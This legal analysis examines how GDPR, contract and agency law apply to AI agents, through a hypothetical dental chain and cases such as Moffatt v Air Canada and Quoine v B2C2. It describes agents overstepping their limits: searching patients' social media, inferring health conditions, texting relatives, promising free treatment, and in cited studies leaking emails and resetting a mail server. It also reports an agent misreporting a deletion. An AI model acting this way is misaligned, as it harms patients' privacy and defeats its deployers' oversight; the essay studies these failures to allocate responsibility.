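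The ICO recommends asking whether an AI agent has the potential to infer and use sensitive data. If it does, the organisation needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception, and has to tell people about the possibility. Or it can consider technical measures that restrict what the agent can infer and use. A controller can assess this potential without predicting what the agent will actually do. An agent with a patient list and a web browser obviously has it. Since the chain almost certainly had no exception for such inferences, it should have restricted the agent or not used it.

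### Assessing the impact beforehand

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people, particularly if it involves new technology. The controller has to describe the planned operations and their purposes, assess whether they are necessary and what risks they create, and set out its safeguards. The AEPD regards AI agents as "undoubtedly a new technology" but does not think every use of them requires an assessment, because the requirement depends on the processing and the type of system. An organisation that has already assessed an activity should review the assessment when it brings in an AI agent.

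It is not obvious how to describe planned operations that an AI agent has yet to choose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a similar difficulty in the EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems mainly by risk. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear limits at deployment and its risks stay relatively stable, and that these assumptions become "brittle" for AI agents. An impact assessment that lists a fixed set of operations relies on much the same assumptions.

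Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine, and it lost money. A second attempt, with improved models and better oversight tools, went substantially better in Anthropic's offices. But the same system lost more than $1,000 running a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The experiment suggests that an assessment based on tests in one setting can miss what happens in another. It is weak evidence of how often AI agents fail today, because it used 2025 models and current ones are much more capable.

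However, an assessment can describe the limits of an AI agent's work without describing each step. The manager could have listed which records the AI agent could open, whom it could message and what it could do without asking. The list would have included "search for patients online" and "message anyone", which would have made the main risks fairly clear without the manager having to predict that the agent would text a particular patient's sister. The AEPD also warns that an AI agent whose reasoning nobody controls may take irreversible actions that affect people.

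The GDPR also requires a controller to review its assessment when the risks change. An annual review may be much too slow for an AI agent that keeps adapting its methods. In a study summarised in the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, Exeter professor Ana Beduschi argues that the GDPR remains an appropriate baseline, but that the safeguards should change as AI agents become more autonomous. She recommends that organisations move from "embedded human involvement and intervention" towards structured, continuing oversight of the whole system, with the ability to adjust or stop autonomous processes. She also calls for documentation, audits and reports of anomalies.

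At the clinics, someone could have monitored the kinds of data the AI agent opened and the people it contacted, instead of approving every message. An alert about the first text to a number outside the patient list might have prevented the next fifty, but it would have come too late to stop the first, which told a relative that the patient was missing appointments. Continuing oversight therefore suits duties that last as long as the processing, such as minimisation, better than it suits the ban on using sensitive data without a legal exception.

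It may also come too late to undo the effects of a mistake. Beduschi warns that erasure becomes harder once personal data have influenced an AI agent's evolving decisions. If the clinics' AI agent had planned a month of messages around its guess about a pregnancy, deleting the guess would not change the plan. The ICO is unsure whether organisations will be able to monitor growing numbers of AI agents effectively, and suggests they may need other AI agents to do the supervising.

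### How outcome duties become due diligence

The Dutch data protection authority has warned that organisations remain fully accountable for the risks of highly autonomous AI agents with broad access to their systems (reported in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). Richard Nevinson of the ICO has similarly said that an AI agent's autonomy does not excuse poor compliance (reported in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The GDPR's wording supports both statements, because it makes the controller responsible for achieving results such as data minimisation and for being able to demonstrate that it has achieved them.

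Reed and colleagues argue that in practice these apparently absolute duties become duties of "due diligence", a standard they place rather higher than reasonable care and skill but some way short of absolute. Once a regulator has issued guidance, its enforcement policy often states or implies that an organisation that followed the guidance will only have to put things right for the future. Regulators also concentrate on governance, meaning whether the organisation identified the risks, introduced safeguards, monitored for failures and corrected them. If it did, an isolated failure hardly justifies a severe penalty.

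This argument rests on regulators' policies and the limits of governance, not on a count of decisions. (Microsoft funded the research, which also argues for bringing AI suppliers within regulation.) But it is plausible, and it fits the CJEU's rule that a regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. In effect, fault matters even for duties that seemed to apply regardless of it. A careful chain whose AI agent still misused some data would have broken the same duty as the dental chain, but could expect much milder treatment.

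The UK does not yet have the guidance that would complete this process for AI agents. Reed and colleagues note that the ICO's existing AI guidance covers only systems from before generative AI. The ICO has said it will clarify its expectations in a code of practice, and *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that it opened a call for evidence with a deadline of 20 November 2026. British deployers have to guess more of what their regulator will regard as diligent than Spanish deployers, who can already work from the AEPD's long list of recommended measures.

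Reed and colleagues also identify a perverse incentive, because better monitoring produces better evidence against the organisation that does it. An organisation that hardly monitors its AI agent can plausibly claim ignorance, but rigorous monitoring removes that excuse and obliges it to intervene. A single finding can also cause problems under several laws. For example, if a bank discovers bias through monitoring that its financial regulator requires, it may also have breached the GDPR and the AI Act. Reed and colleagues expect organisations to prefer not to know when the knowledge would come too late to prevent harm but would still establish their responsibility.

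Ignorance should be a poor legal defence for the dental chain. The chain has to demonstrate its compliance, which is difficult without records, and it could still be fined for negligence even if it did not know what the AI agent did. The ICO also says in its enforcement policy, which Reed and colleagues quote, that it will take account of self-reporting and strong accountability arrangements.

But these rules matter only once somebody has discovered the problem. The manager learned what the AI agent was doing from complaints, and a patient is likely to complain if his sister gets a text about him. If the agent only read a patient's posts and contacted no one, she doesn't know there is anything to complain about. If the chain kept no logs, it may be unable to tell her even if she asks. To make monitoring worthwhile, regulators would have to treat missing logs as a serious failure and penalise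 it more heavily than the mistakes that a well-kept log reveals.

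## Who is the controller when several parties shape what the AI agent does?

So far the dental chain has been the only organisation that could be held responsible for the AI agent, but many deployers use an agent run by another company. Suppose the chain subscribes to an AI agent that a supplier hosts. The supplier has switched on web search by default, set the memory to keep notes for a year and written standing instructions on how to plan a task. The AI agent uses another company's language model to reason, reads posts on a social network and sends texts through a messaging service. Other companies have decided parts of the method before the manager types her goal.

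The ICO puts the division of controller and processor roles at the top of its list of new data protection risks from AI agents. According to IAPP's *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*, Anahita Valakche of Microsoft has complained that regulators think in terms of one provider and one deployer. Her company often fine-tunes several models and combines them into systems that interact with other systems.

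The chain remains a controller in nearly every version of this arrangement. It is less clear whether the supplier also becomes one, and the Spanish and UK regulators lean towards different answers.

### Processors, joint controllers and separate controllers

A processor must follow its controller's documented instructions. In an example from *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), company X tells company Y to gather and analyse survey data on X's customers, so X is the controller and Y is the processor. Y may not subcontract without X's consent, and it stays liable to X for what the subcontractor does. If X and Y decided together why and how to process the data, they would be joint controllers. If each decided for itself, they would be separate controllers, even if one passed data to the other.

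Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing becomes the controller for that processing. If Y used the survey answers to sell its own insurance, it would take on all of a controller's obligations to X's customers and would need a legal ground, which it probably doesn't have. It would still be a processor for the survey itself.

One of the CJEU's best-known judgments on joint control, *Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein* (2018), concerned a German education company that ran a Facebook fan page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience, so the company never saw any personal data. The Court still held that the company was a joint controller, because it had enabled Facebook to place the cookies by opening the page and could set criteria for the statistics. The Court added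 that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, since they may take part at different stages and to different degrees.

The plug-in in *Fashion ID* was Facebook's "Like" button on an online clothing retailer's website. It sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it or had a Facebook account. The retailer was a joint controller only for collecting the data and passing them on. After that, according to *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025), the two companies went back to being controller and third party.

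After these judgments, a party with a small share of the control can be a controller, and lawyers have to divide an activity into steps to decide who controls each one. But the Court was using joint control to make a platform's customer a controller. Nobody disputed that Facebook, which had designed the tool, was a controller, because it used the data for its own advertising business. With a bought-in AI agent, the customer is already a controller, and the doubt is whether the designer is one too. The Facebook cases therefore give only limited support for treating a supplier as a controller if it has no use of its own for the data.

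### The Spanish regulator's scenarios

The AEPD suggests determining each outside company's role by asking what role it would have if a person did the AI agent's work.

If an AI agent runs entirely on the controller's own systems, there are no roles to divide between parties. For this to apply at the clinics, the chain would have to run the language model on its own computers too.

Where the AI agent uses an outside service, such as a language model, the answer depends on what it sends. A service that supplies opening hours or share prices has no role under data protection law if it cannot link the request to a particular user. The same is true of a service that translates or reasons about text containing no personal data. If the service does link requests to a user in order to do its job, for instance to save the context of a conversation, it is a processor. It is also a processor if the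 AI agent sends it personal data as part of the controller's own activity. The model company would therefore become a processor once the AI agent sent it a patient's name. (Strictly, it would be a sub-processor, because the supplier hired it.)

When an AI agent takes personal data from an outside source such as a public register, however, the AEPD sees one controller passing data to another. It takes the same view when a clinic's AI agent sends treatment costs to a patient's insurer. On that reasoning, the social network is the controller for its own platform, and the chain is the controller for whatever data the AI agent copies from that platform.

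In the last scenario, which is the one the chain has chosen, the client buys the AI agent as a service. The AEPD treats the supplier as a processor to the extent that it handles personal data within the client's original activity. It compares the supplier to a travel agency that an employer hires to book staff trips, and says the agency should offer the same guarantees whether people or software do the booking. The client must document the data flows and identify the role of each party, including any sub-processors.

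The AEPD treats separately any use of the data for purposes unrelated to the client's, such as retraining language models. It also warns that an AI agent might accept a website's terms or give consent on somebody's behalf, which could create a new relationship between that person and the website's operator. It calls for some control over such automated consent.

The travel agency is a convenient comparison because booking a trip involves few choices about personal data. The instruction "Reduce missed appointments" leaves far more of those choices open. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares the GDPR with India's data protection law, finds that both treat an AI agent as the controller's instrument. The paper calls this analysis "the simplest and the least adequate" because it identifies who is liable for the processing but does not settle whether the action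 was authorised, proportionate or reversible.

### Does a supplier that sets the defaults only follow instructions?

The UK regulator is much more willing to call a supplier a joint controller. ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation on the generative AI supply chain, sets out its "emerging thinking" on cases where one organisation deploys a model that another has developed. The developer may have no role at all if it has only made a product that others use. It may be a processor, provided the client can influence both the purposes and means of the processing and has enough information to check that it is lawful. The two may be joint controllers if both help decide how and why the processing happens.

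The ICO expects joint control to be common, particularly with "closed-access" models, where clients cannot see or change the developer's decisions, which can partly determine how the client will process data. It notes that many companies have described themselves as controller and processor when joint control may be more accurate, and it urges developers to reconsider this description.

In one of its scenarios, which fits AI agents especially well, company B gives company C access to B's users' queries to analyse their sentiment. If B's instructions are high-level and C "uses a lot of its own judgement", C could be a joint controller. The clinic manager's instruction was also very high-level.

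The supplier exercised judgement when it chose the defaults for all its clients. Unlike C's staff, it exercised no judgement about B's data in particular, and nobody there had heard of the clinics. The supplier would object on that ground, but the CJEU did not require a decision about a particular person's data in *Google Spain*. The supplier's better objection is that Google ran its search engine for its own purposes.

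In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Luca Nannini and colleagues take a more procedural approach. They read the AEPD as attributing the processing to the controller that "deploys the system and determines its purposes and essential means". They say any supplier that runs an AI agent for a business client should document whether it is a controller, a processor or a joint controller, and should decide this by legal rather than technical analysis. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't tell the supplier which role it has. Their reading of the AEPD also assumes that whoever deploys the AI agent determines the essential means, but here the supplier set the storage period.

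Much of the disagreement is about purpose. The European Data Protection Board says in its Guidelines that a company is a processor if it pursues no purpose of its own and is merely paid for its services. The ICO finds "shared objectives" more easily and gives more weight to influence over the means. The Board's view fits the wording of the GDPR better, since both the definition of a controller and Article 28(10) refer to purposes *and* means. But the Board also says the controller must decide the essential means, so a supplier that does not let its client make those choices does not fit well as a processor either.

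The default web search tool determines the sources of the data, and the ICO counts that choice among the "overarching decisions" that make an organisation a controller. If the supplier described the tool clearly and the chain could have switched it off, the chain adopted the choice by leaving it on. If the supplier hid the tool or made it impossible to switch off, it is hard to say that the chain decided anything about it.

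Memory works in much the same way until the supplier uses the notes for its own purposes. If it pools notes from all its clients to learn which messages bring patients back, it is a controller for that pooling, whatever the contract says. In one of the ICO's scenarios, a developer acting as a processor may not train its base model on a client's data unless the client agrees to transfer the data to the developer as a separate controller.

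Planning behaviour is the hardest to classify. A standing instruction such as "find the causes of the problem before acting" does not mention data or people, yet it could easily lead an AI agent to search patients' social media. The supplier wrote the instruction without the clinics in mind, and the chain probably never read it, so neither chose the search in the ordinary sense. Because the search served only the chain's purpose, a court would probably still treat the chain as the controller and the supplier as a processor.

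The supplier's position is weaker if the hosted AI agent breaks an express instruction, for example by texting relatives after the chain had banned contact with them. A processor is liable for damage when it acts outside the controller's lawful instructions. The chain could also invoke the exception from the Lithuanian app case, under which a controller escapes a fine if nobody could reasonably think it had agreed to what its processor did. The supplier might reply that it had no purpose of its own, but the chain need not prove otherwise, because the Court listed processing for the processor's own purposes as a separate ground for the exception. A chain that ran the software itself could use neither argument, because it would have no processor.

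A careful chain may therefore be safer from fines if it rents an AI agent than if it installs identical software on its own computers. If the chain installs the software and the supplier never receives patient data, the supplier may have no role under the GDPR, even though it chose the same defaults in both cases. This is a strange way to allocate responsibility for design, but it follows from a law that mainly regulates those who process data rather than those who build the tools.

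### Who answers for each step at the clinics

| Step | Who settled it | Who answers under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the patient list | The chain, by giving access | The chain as controller, the supplier as processor, the model company as sub-processor |
| Searching social media | The AI agent, using the supplier's default tool | The chain; the supplier jointly, on the ICO's approach, if the chain could not see or change the default; the network separately for its own platform |
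| Inferring a pregnancy or depression | The AI agent, using the outside model | The chain as controller, the supplier as processor, the model company as sub-processor |
| Keeping the inference for a year | The supplier's default | The chain; the supplier jointly, on the ICO's approach, if the setting was hidden or fixed |
| Texting relatives | The AI agent | The chain; the supplier too if the chain had forbidden it |
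| Reusing the notes to improve the product | The supplier | The supplier as controller; the chain for the transfer, if it agreed to one |

A patient can exercise her rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever they have agreed between themselves. If several parties are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can divide the cost among themselves. The chain is a controller for almost every step, so having the supplier as a controller too helps her most when the chain is insolvent or cannot tell her what happened.

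The parties in the chain may well be unable to tell her. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, that the logs a supervisor needs may be under another party's control. A processor must help its client answer patients' requests, but it can only hand over records it kept.

Joint control would be burdensome for the supplier. According to *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025), the CJEU requires each joint controller to establish its own legitimate interest, so the supplier could not rely on the chain's. The supplier would also need its own exception to process health data, and even the chain probably doesn't have one. A supplier that wants to remain a processor therefore has good reason to make its defaults visible and easy to change.

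### When a private person runs the AI agent

A patient might have her own AI agent. She asks it to move her dental appointment, and it reads her messages to find out when her sister can look after the children. It learns that the sister has chemotherapy on Thursdays, saves this in its memory and books a Friday. A clinic would need a special exception to record that fact about someone who isn't its patient. The patient doesn't need one because the GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so the sister cannot use it to make the patient disclose or delete the note.

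The CJEU reads this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish was not covered because she had published details of her colleagues on a web page, including one colleague's foot injury. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner did not qualify because his security camera also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. So if the AI agent posted the sister's treatment dates on a public page, the patient would probably become a controller. It is less certain that she would become one if the agent searched the web and compiled a private file on her neighbours, because she would be collecting data from outside her home but not sharing it. An AI agent that picks its own methods could therefore take its user outside the exemption without her noticing.

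The exemption does not automatically make the supplier the controller in her place. The GDPR's recitals say that the regulation still applies to controllers or processors "which provide the means" for personal activities, but they don't say which a supplier is. A supplier that trains its models on the sister's messages has its own purpose and is a controller for the training. If it only stores and retrieves the messages for its customer, it looks more like a processor. As a processor, it would have to keep the data secure, but nobody would owe the sister an explanation or need a legal ground for using her health data.

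A court could avoid that result by holding that the supplier determined the means when it designed the memory and tools, and that offering a personalised assistant is a purpose of its own. A private customer is even less able than a dental chain to understand or change the design. This argument is attractive and supported by the CJEU's concern for effective protection, but it stretches the idea of a purpose quite far.

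Regulators have begun to discuss personal AI agents without settling who the controller is. The ICO (2026) expects these agents to pay for goods, book flights and help with household finances, and has promised to ensure that developers and deployers know what the law requires. The ICO report on AI agents recognises that a personal assistant may need information about people its user deals with. Because most members of the public lack the skills to govern such a system, the report makes suppliers responsible for good governance before the sale and for providing products that suit their customers. It does not call suppliers controllers of everything the assistant handles.

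The French government's AI and digital council, CIANum, addressed the user's side in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026). The council and the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published the note jointly on 20 July 2026. Norton Rose Fulbright points out that it is not binding. CIANum insists that a controller must remain identifiable, but concedes that people may struggle to find out which AI agent collected their data and whom to ask about them. It wants users to be able to see the data, AI agents and outside services involved in each task, and suggests that the European Data Protection Board issue recommendations on AI agents. Most of the note concerns the user's own data, so it is of little help to the sister. The AEPD's guidance does not cover domestic use.

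The Dutch authority issued a more urgent warning on 12 February 2026, about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse* (2026) reports that the authority said users give the software full access to their computer, including email and files. According to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026), the authority told users and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems.

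OpenClaw also shows how little protection the GDPR may give the sister. The software runs on the user's own machine. If the language model runs there too, the developers receive no data and the user is exempt, so nobody has any obligations to the sister under the GDPR. If OpenClaw instead sends her messages to a commercial model, the company that runs the model has obligations, though perhaps only those of a processor.

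## Is a deployer bound by the promises and deals its AI agent makes?

The clinics' AI agent promised one patient free treatment if he came to his appointment. Contract law and agency law govern whether the chain is bound by that promise, and both have applied for centuries to people who commit others to deals those others never saw. The chain very probably has to treat him for free, unless he knew or should have realised that the offer was a mistake. That answer is more certain than the GDPR's answer about controllers. Lawyers disagree much more about why the chain is bound than about whether it is, because an AI agent is not a legal agent.

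### How a legal agent binds a principal

A receptionist who made the same promise would have had actual authority if she reasonably believed that the chain wanted her to make such offers. As Kolt notes, the Restatement of Agency extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A legal agent has to interpret her instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what they mean. A receptionist told only to reduce missed appointments might reasonably waive a late fee, but she could hardly think she was allowed to give away a crown.

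Patients can't see a receptionist's instructions, so agency law protects them through apparent authority. The chain put her at the front desk and gave her the clinic's messaging account, so a patient may reasonably assume that she can make the kinds of offers clinics commonly make. A private instruction never to offer discounts would not help the chain unless the patient knew about it. Desai and Riedl explain that without this rule, principals could keep their profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, and outsiders could never rely on a legal agent.

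If she had neither kind of authority, the chain could still bind itself later by ratifying the deal, which means accepting an act that someone did on its behalf without authority. It can ratify by saying so or by its conduct, for instance by treating the patient and waiving the bill, but only if it knows the important facts. It must accept the whole deal or none of it.

In return for this power, the receptionist owes the chain loyalty and reasonable care, and she must obey its lawful instructions and tell it what it would want to know. If she promises a patient a free crown against orders, the chain may have to honour the promise, but it can dismiss her and claim its loss from her. If the promise doesn't bind the chain, the patient may have a claim against her personally, because someone who contracts in another's name normally guarantees that they have the authority to do so.

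### Why an AI agent can commit the chain without being its legal agent

An AI agent can't take on the duties of a legal agent, because agency requires both sides to agree and, as Desai and Riedl point out, software cannot agree to anything. The threat of a lawsuit or lost pay also doesn't influence software the way it would a receptionist.

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that AI agents fail all of the duties. On loyalty, they cite a 2026 test of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. On disclosure, they describe an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names that were still in its working context. Another AI agent gave 124 emails containing sensitive personal data to someone other than its owner who said the request was urgent. A third reset a whole mail server to delete one email.

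Some of this evidence will soon be out of date, because newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. The point about consent will still hold, since it doesn't depend on how capable the software is. But neither point helps much in deciding whether the patient is owed his free treatment, because Cheong and colleagues examine the duties between the legal agent and the principal, and he is outside that relationship. The Restatement allows someone with limited legal capacity, such as a child, to bind a principal, although the child may not be fully liable for her own breaches. So an actor can commit someone else without being able to bear all of a legal agent's duties.

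Treating the message as the chain's own is a simpler way to reach the same result. Contract law generally judges a promise by what a reasonable recipient would understand from it, and the patient received a text from his dentist's number. A supermarket whose till prints a discount voucher can't refuse it on the ground that the till had no authority to issue it. The Restatement's view of programs as their users' instruments rests on this approach.

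Calling the AI agent a tool may protect outsiders better than calling it a legal agent. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who notes that a principal is not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority. Chesterman thinks agency law stops being useful where AI systems are most autonomous, because it lets the user avoid liability just when the software has gone beyond the user's direction. By contrast, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt also quotes, thinks agency law suits AI agents rather well, because it already accounts for legal agents who use discretion and sometimes defy their instructions.

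### Statutes for contracts that no human reviewed

American legislators dealt with much of this before language models existed. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. The term is unhelpful because the Act's official commentary treats such a program as a tool.

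Under the version of Section 14 in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent and a human can also form a contract. This rule for agents and humans fits the clinics, where software made the offer and a person accepted it. A clinic chain in West Virginia could not escape the promise merely because the manager never saw it.

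But section 14 only removes an objection. It leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law and has no rule for software that makes a foolish offer. The Act lets people undo some of their own mistakes when they deal with an electronic agent that gives them no chance to make corrections. A business whose electronic agent makes a mistake has no matching right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

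The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which directly addresses the foolish offer, in July 2024. A model law has no force until a legislature passes it, so UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for states that might enact it. The Model Law covers systems that can act without human review, including ones that don't always produce the same output from the same input, so AI agents fall within it.

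Article 7 attributes an automated system's action first according to any procedure the parties have agreed. The European Law Institute is drafting standard terms that businesses could use for such dealings. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft from May, which the Institute has not yet approved. A dental patient will never have signed such terms. When the parties have agreed no procedure, Article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

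The guide explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action. Courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits and who benefited. The person need not know about the individual operations, and an unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. All three factors support attributing the action to the chain. This rule avoids the difficulty with the GDPR's word "determines" because it applies even though the manager did not choose the method.

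The exception is in Article 8, which is optional. It stops the other party from relying on an action if the party using the system "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

If the clinics' AI agent ordered 40,000 boxes of gloves instead of 40, the wholesaler couldn't insist on payment. The chain had no reason to expect such an order, and a wholesaler who had supplied it for years would surely suspect a mistake. If the agent ordered 60 boxes, the wholesaler would have no reason to suspect anything, and the chain would have to pay.

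The first condition will cause trouble as AI agents become familiar. Anyone who gives an open-ended goal to software that improvises can expect it to do something odd, but not any particular odd thing. The guide says that Article 8 concerns the output on which the other party relies, not the operations that led to it, so a court would have to ask whether the chain could have expected *this offer*. The guide also counts information about how the system works as relevant, while accepting that a user might not understand it. A chain whose supplier had warned it about unauthorised discounts would find the exception hard to use, even against a patient who knew perfectly well that something had gone wrong. (It could still try the ordinary law of mistake, which the Model Law preserves.)

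### Whose knowledge counts

An exception based on what the other party knew is easy to apply when that party is a human. It was harder to apply in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, because both sides used software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems left the exchange with hardly any orders. Quoine's software then closed out some other customers' positions by buying ether for them at the best price available. That price was B2C2's standing offer of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set it as a fallback in case market data ran short.

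Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades had no legal effect because the customers had made a fundamental mistake about the price, and that B2C2 should be treated as having known of the mistake. But no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The majority held that, for programs that always respond to the same input in the same way, the court should look at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. B2C2's programmer had not foreseen that someone would trade at that price by mistake, so B2C2 won its contract claim. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

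The majority's method is hard to apply to AI agents. B2C2's programmer had at least picked the number 10, whereas nobody at the clinics' supplier thought about free dental treatment. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule for inferring what a system's user intended or knew from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but dropped the idea and left the matter to courts. At the clinics, the manager is the best candidate for the person whose knowledge matters, since she chose the goal and the tools, but she knew very little of what the AI agent did.

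Suppose the patient also has an AI agent, which negotiates over the appointment until the chain's AI agent includes a free crown. The patient's AI agent might note that the clinic has probably made an error, and the patient might never read the note. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, the patient did not know of the error. Mance's approach looks better here, because otherwise customers could exploit obvious mistakes by making sure that only their software detected them. Article 8 leads to a similar result, since it covers what a party could reasonably be expected to have known.

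### When the AI agent misinforms a customer

A customer who can't enforce a promise may still be able to claim compensation for bad information. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow refunds after the journey. He flew and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

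Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this remarkable and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also held that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt, the customer, about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

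The tribunal found Air Canada liable to Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation and did not enforce a promise. Desai and Riedl describe the case as one in which software promised a price that the airline did not want to offer, which fits the facts but not the legal ground. Negligent misrepresentation requires fault, and Air Canada's fault was failing to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have a defence to a claim like Moffatt's. Testing would be no defence to a contract claim, where it is enough that the chatbot's promise is attributed to the company. The decision also comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

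### When the supplier could be the one acting

A supplier, unlike its software, is a legal person that can agree to act for somebody and can pay damages. A court could therefore treat the supplier as the deployer's legal agent and the AI agent as the supplier's tool. A federal court in California moved towards this approach in *Mobley v Workday*, a discrimination case about software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software without getting one. He received one rejection at 1.50 am, less than an hour after applying.

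In July 2024 a federal court in California refused to dismiss Derek Mobley's claim that Workday was the employers' agent under federal discrimination law. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring, rejecting candidates, to Workday, and that its software took part in the decision rather than simply applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

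*Mobley* concerns the meaning of "agent" in discrimination statutes, so it doesn't establish that suppliers can sign contracts for their customers. Its reasoning could still be used against the clinics' supplier. If the chain had handed the whole job of dealing with absent patients to a hosted service, a court could say that the supplier was doing the chain's work as well as selling it software.

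The federal appeals court for the western states took a quite different view of a supplier's role in *Amazon v Perplexity*. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for users. Retail Insight Network reports that Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law, which prohibit unauthorised access to computers. The trial judge held that Comet did not have Amazon's permission just because a shopper had given it her password. Search Engine Journal reports that the judge treated the user's consent and the platform's authorisation as separate requirements.

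The Ninth Circuit reversed her ruling on 4 August 2026. It held that when a user gives the Assistant a task on Amazon's site, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Californian claim failed for the same reasons (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

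The ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, and the case has gone back to the trial court. It also interprets "access" in anti-hacking laws, so it does not decide who is party to a purchase. But like UNCITRAL's Article 7, it attributes the AI agent's act to the person who set the agent to work. This protects the supplier at the user's expense, because if the agent breaks a website's terms, the website has a good argument that the user broke them.

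The way the Assistant works makes the result less obvious than it sounds. According to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. Perplexity's system works out where to click to buy what the user has asked for.

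Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls the companies that design and market AI agents "shadow principals" because they have persistent, extensive and mostly hidden influence over what an AI agent does while it supposedly acts for its user. She argues that agency law doesn't deal adequately with this arrangement. Ordinary agency law allows a legal agent to serve two principals only if both give informed consent, and a user who doesn't know about the second principal can't consent to it.

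Lee's point is strongest where the supplier's interests conflict with the deployer's. Suppose the clinics' AI agent buys gloves from a wholesaler that pays the supplier a commission, although another wholesaler is cheaper. The order still binds the clinic chain if the wholesaler dealt honestly, but older cases about bribed legal agents suggest that the chain could cancel the contract if the wholesaler was paying for secret favours. The supplier gained nothing from the promise of free treatment, so that promise involves no such conflict.

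### What agency law is still good for

The scholars disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and does not argue that courts should apply it directly. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without saying which platform to use or what marketing is acceptable. A human legal agent would have to interpret that instruction in the user's interests and check with the user when in doubt. Kolt suggests building AI agents that are uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. A clinic's AI agent built this way might have asked the manager before giving anything away.

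Desai and Riedl also reject applying agency law directly to AI agents. They use it to identify harms to avoid and look to engineering for remedies, especially the programming interfaces through which one company's software interacts with another's. They argue that software can be designed to report to its user and have little room to depart from instructions, and that a business can give outsiders reliable information about what its AI agent is allowed to do.

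An AI agent can sometimes complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation, although some have claimed otherwise. Amazon objected to Perplexity's Assistant and went to court over it, but the Assistant could still shop on Amazon because it used the customer's own browser and login. An interface restrains an AI agent only if the agent has to use it.

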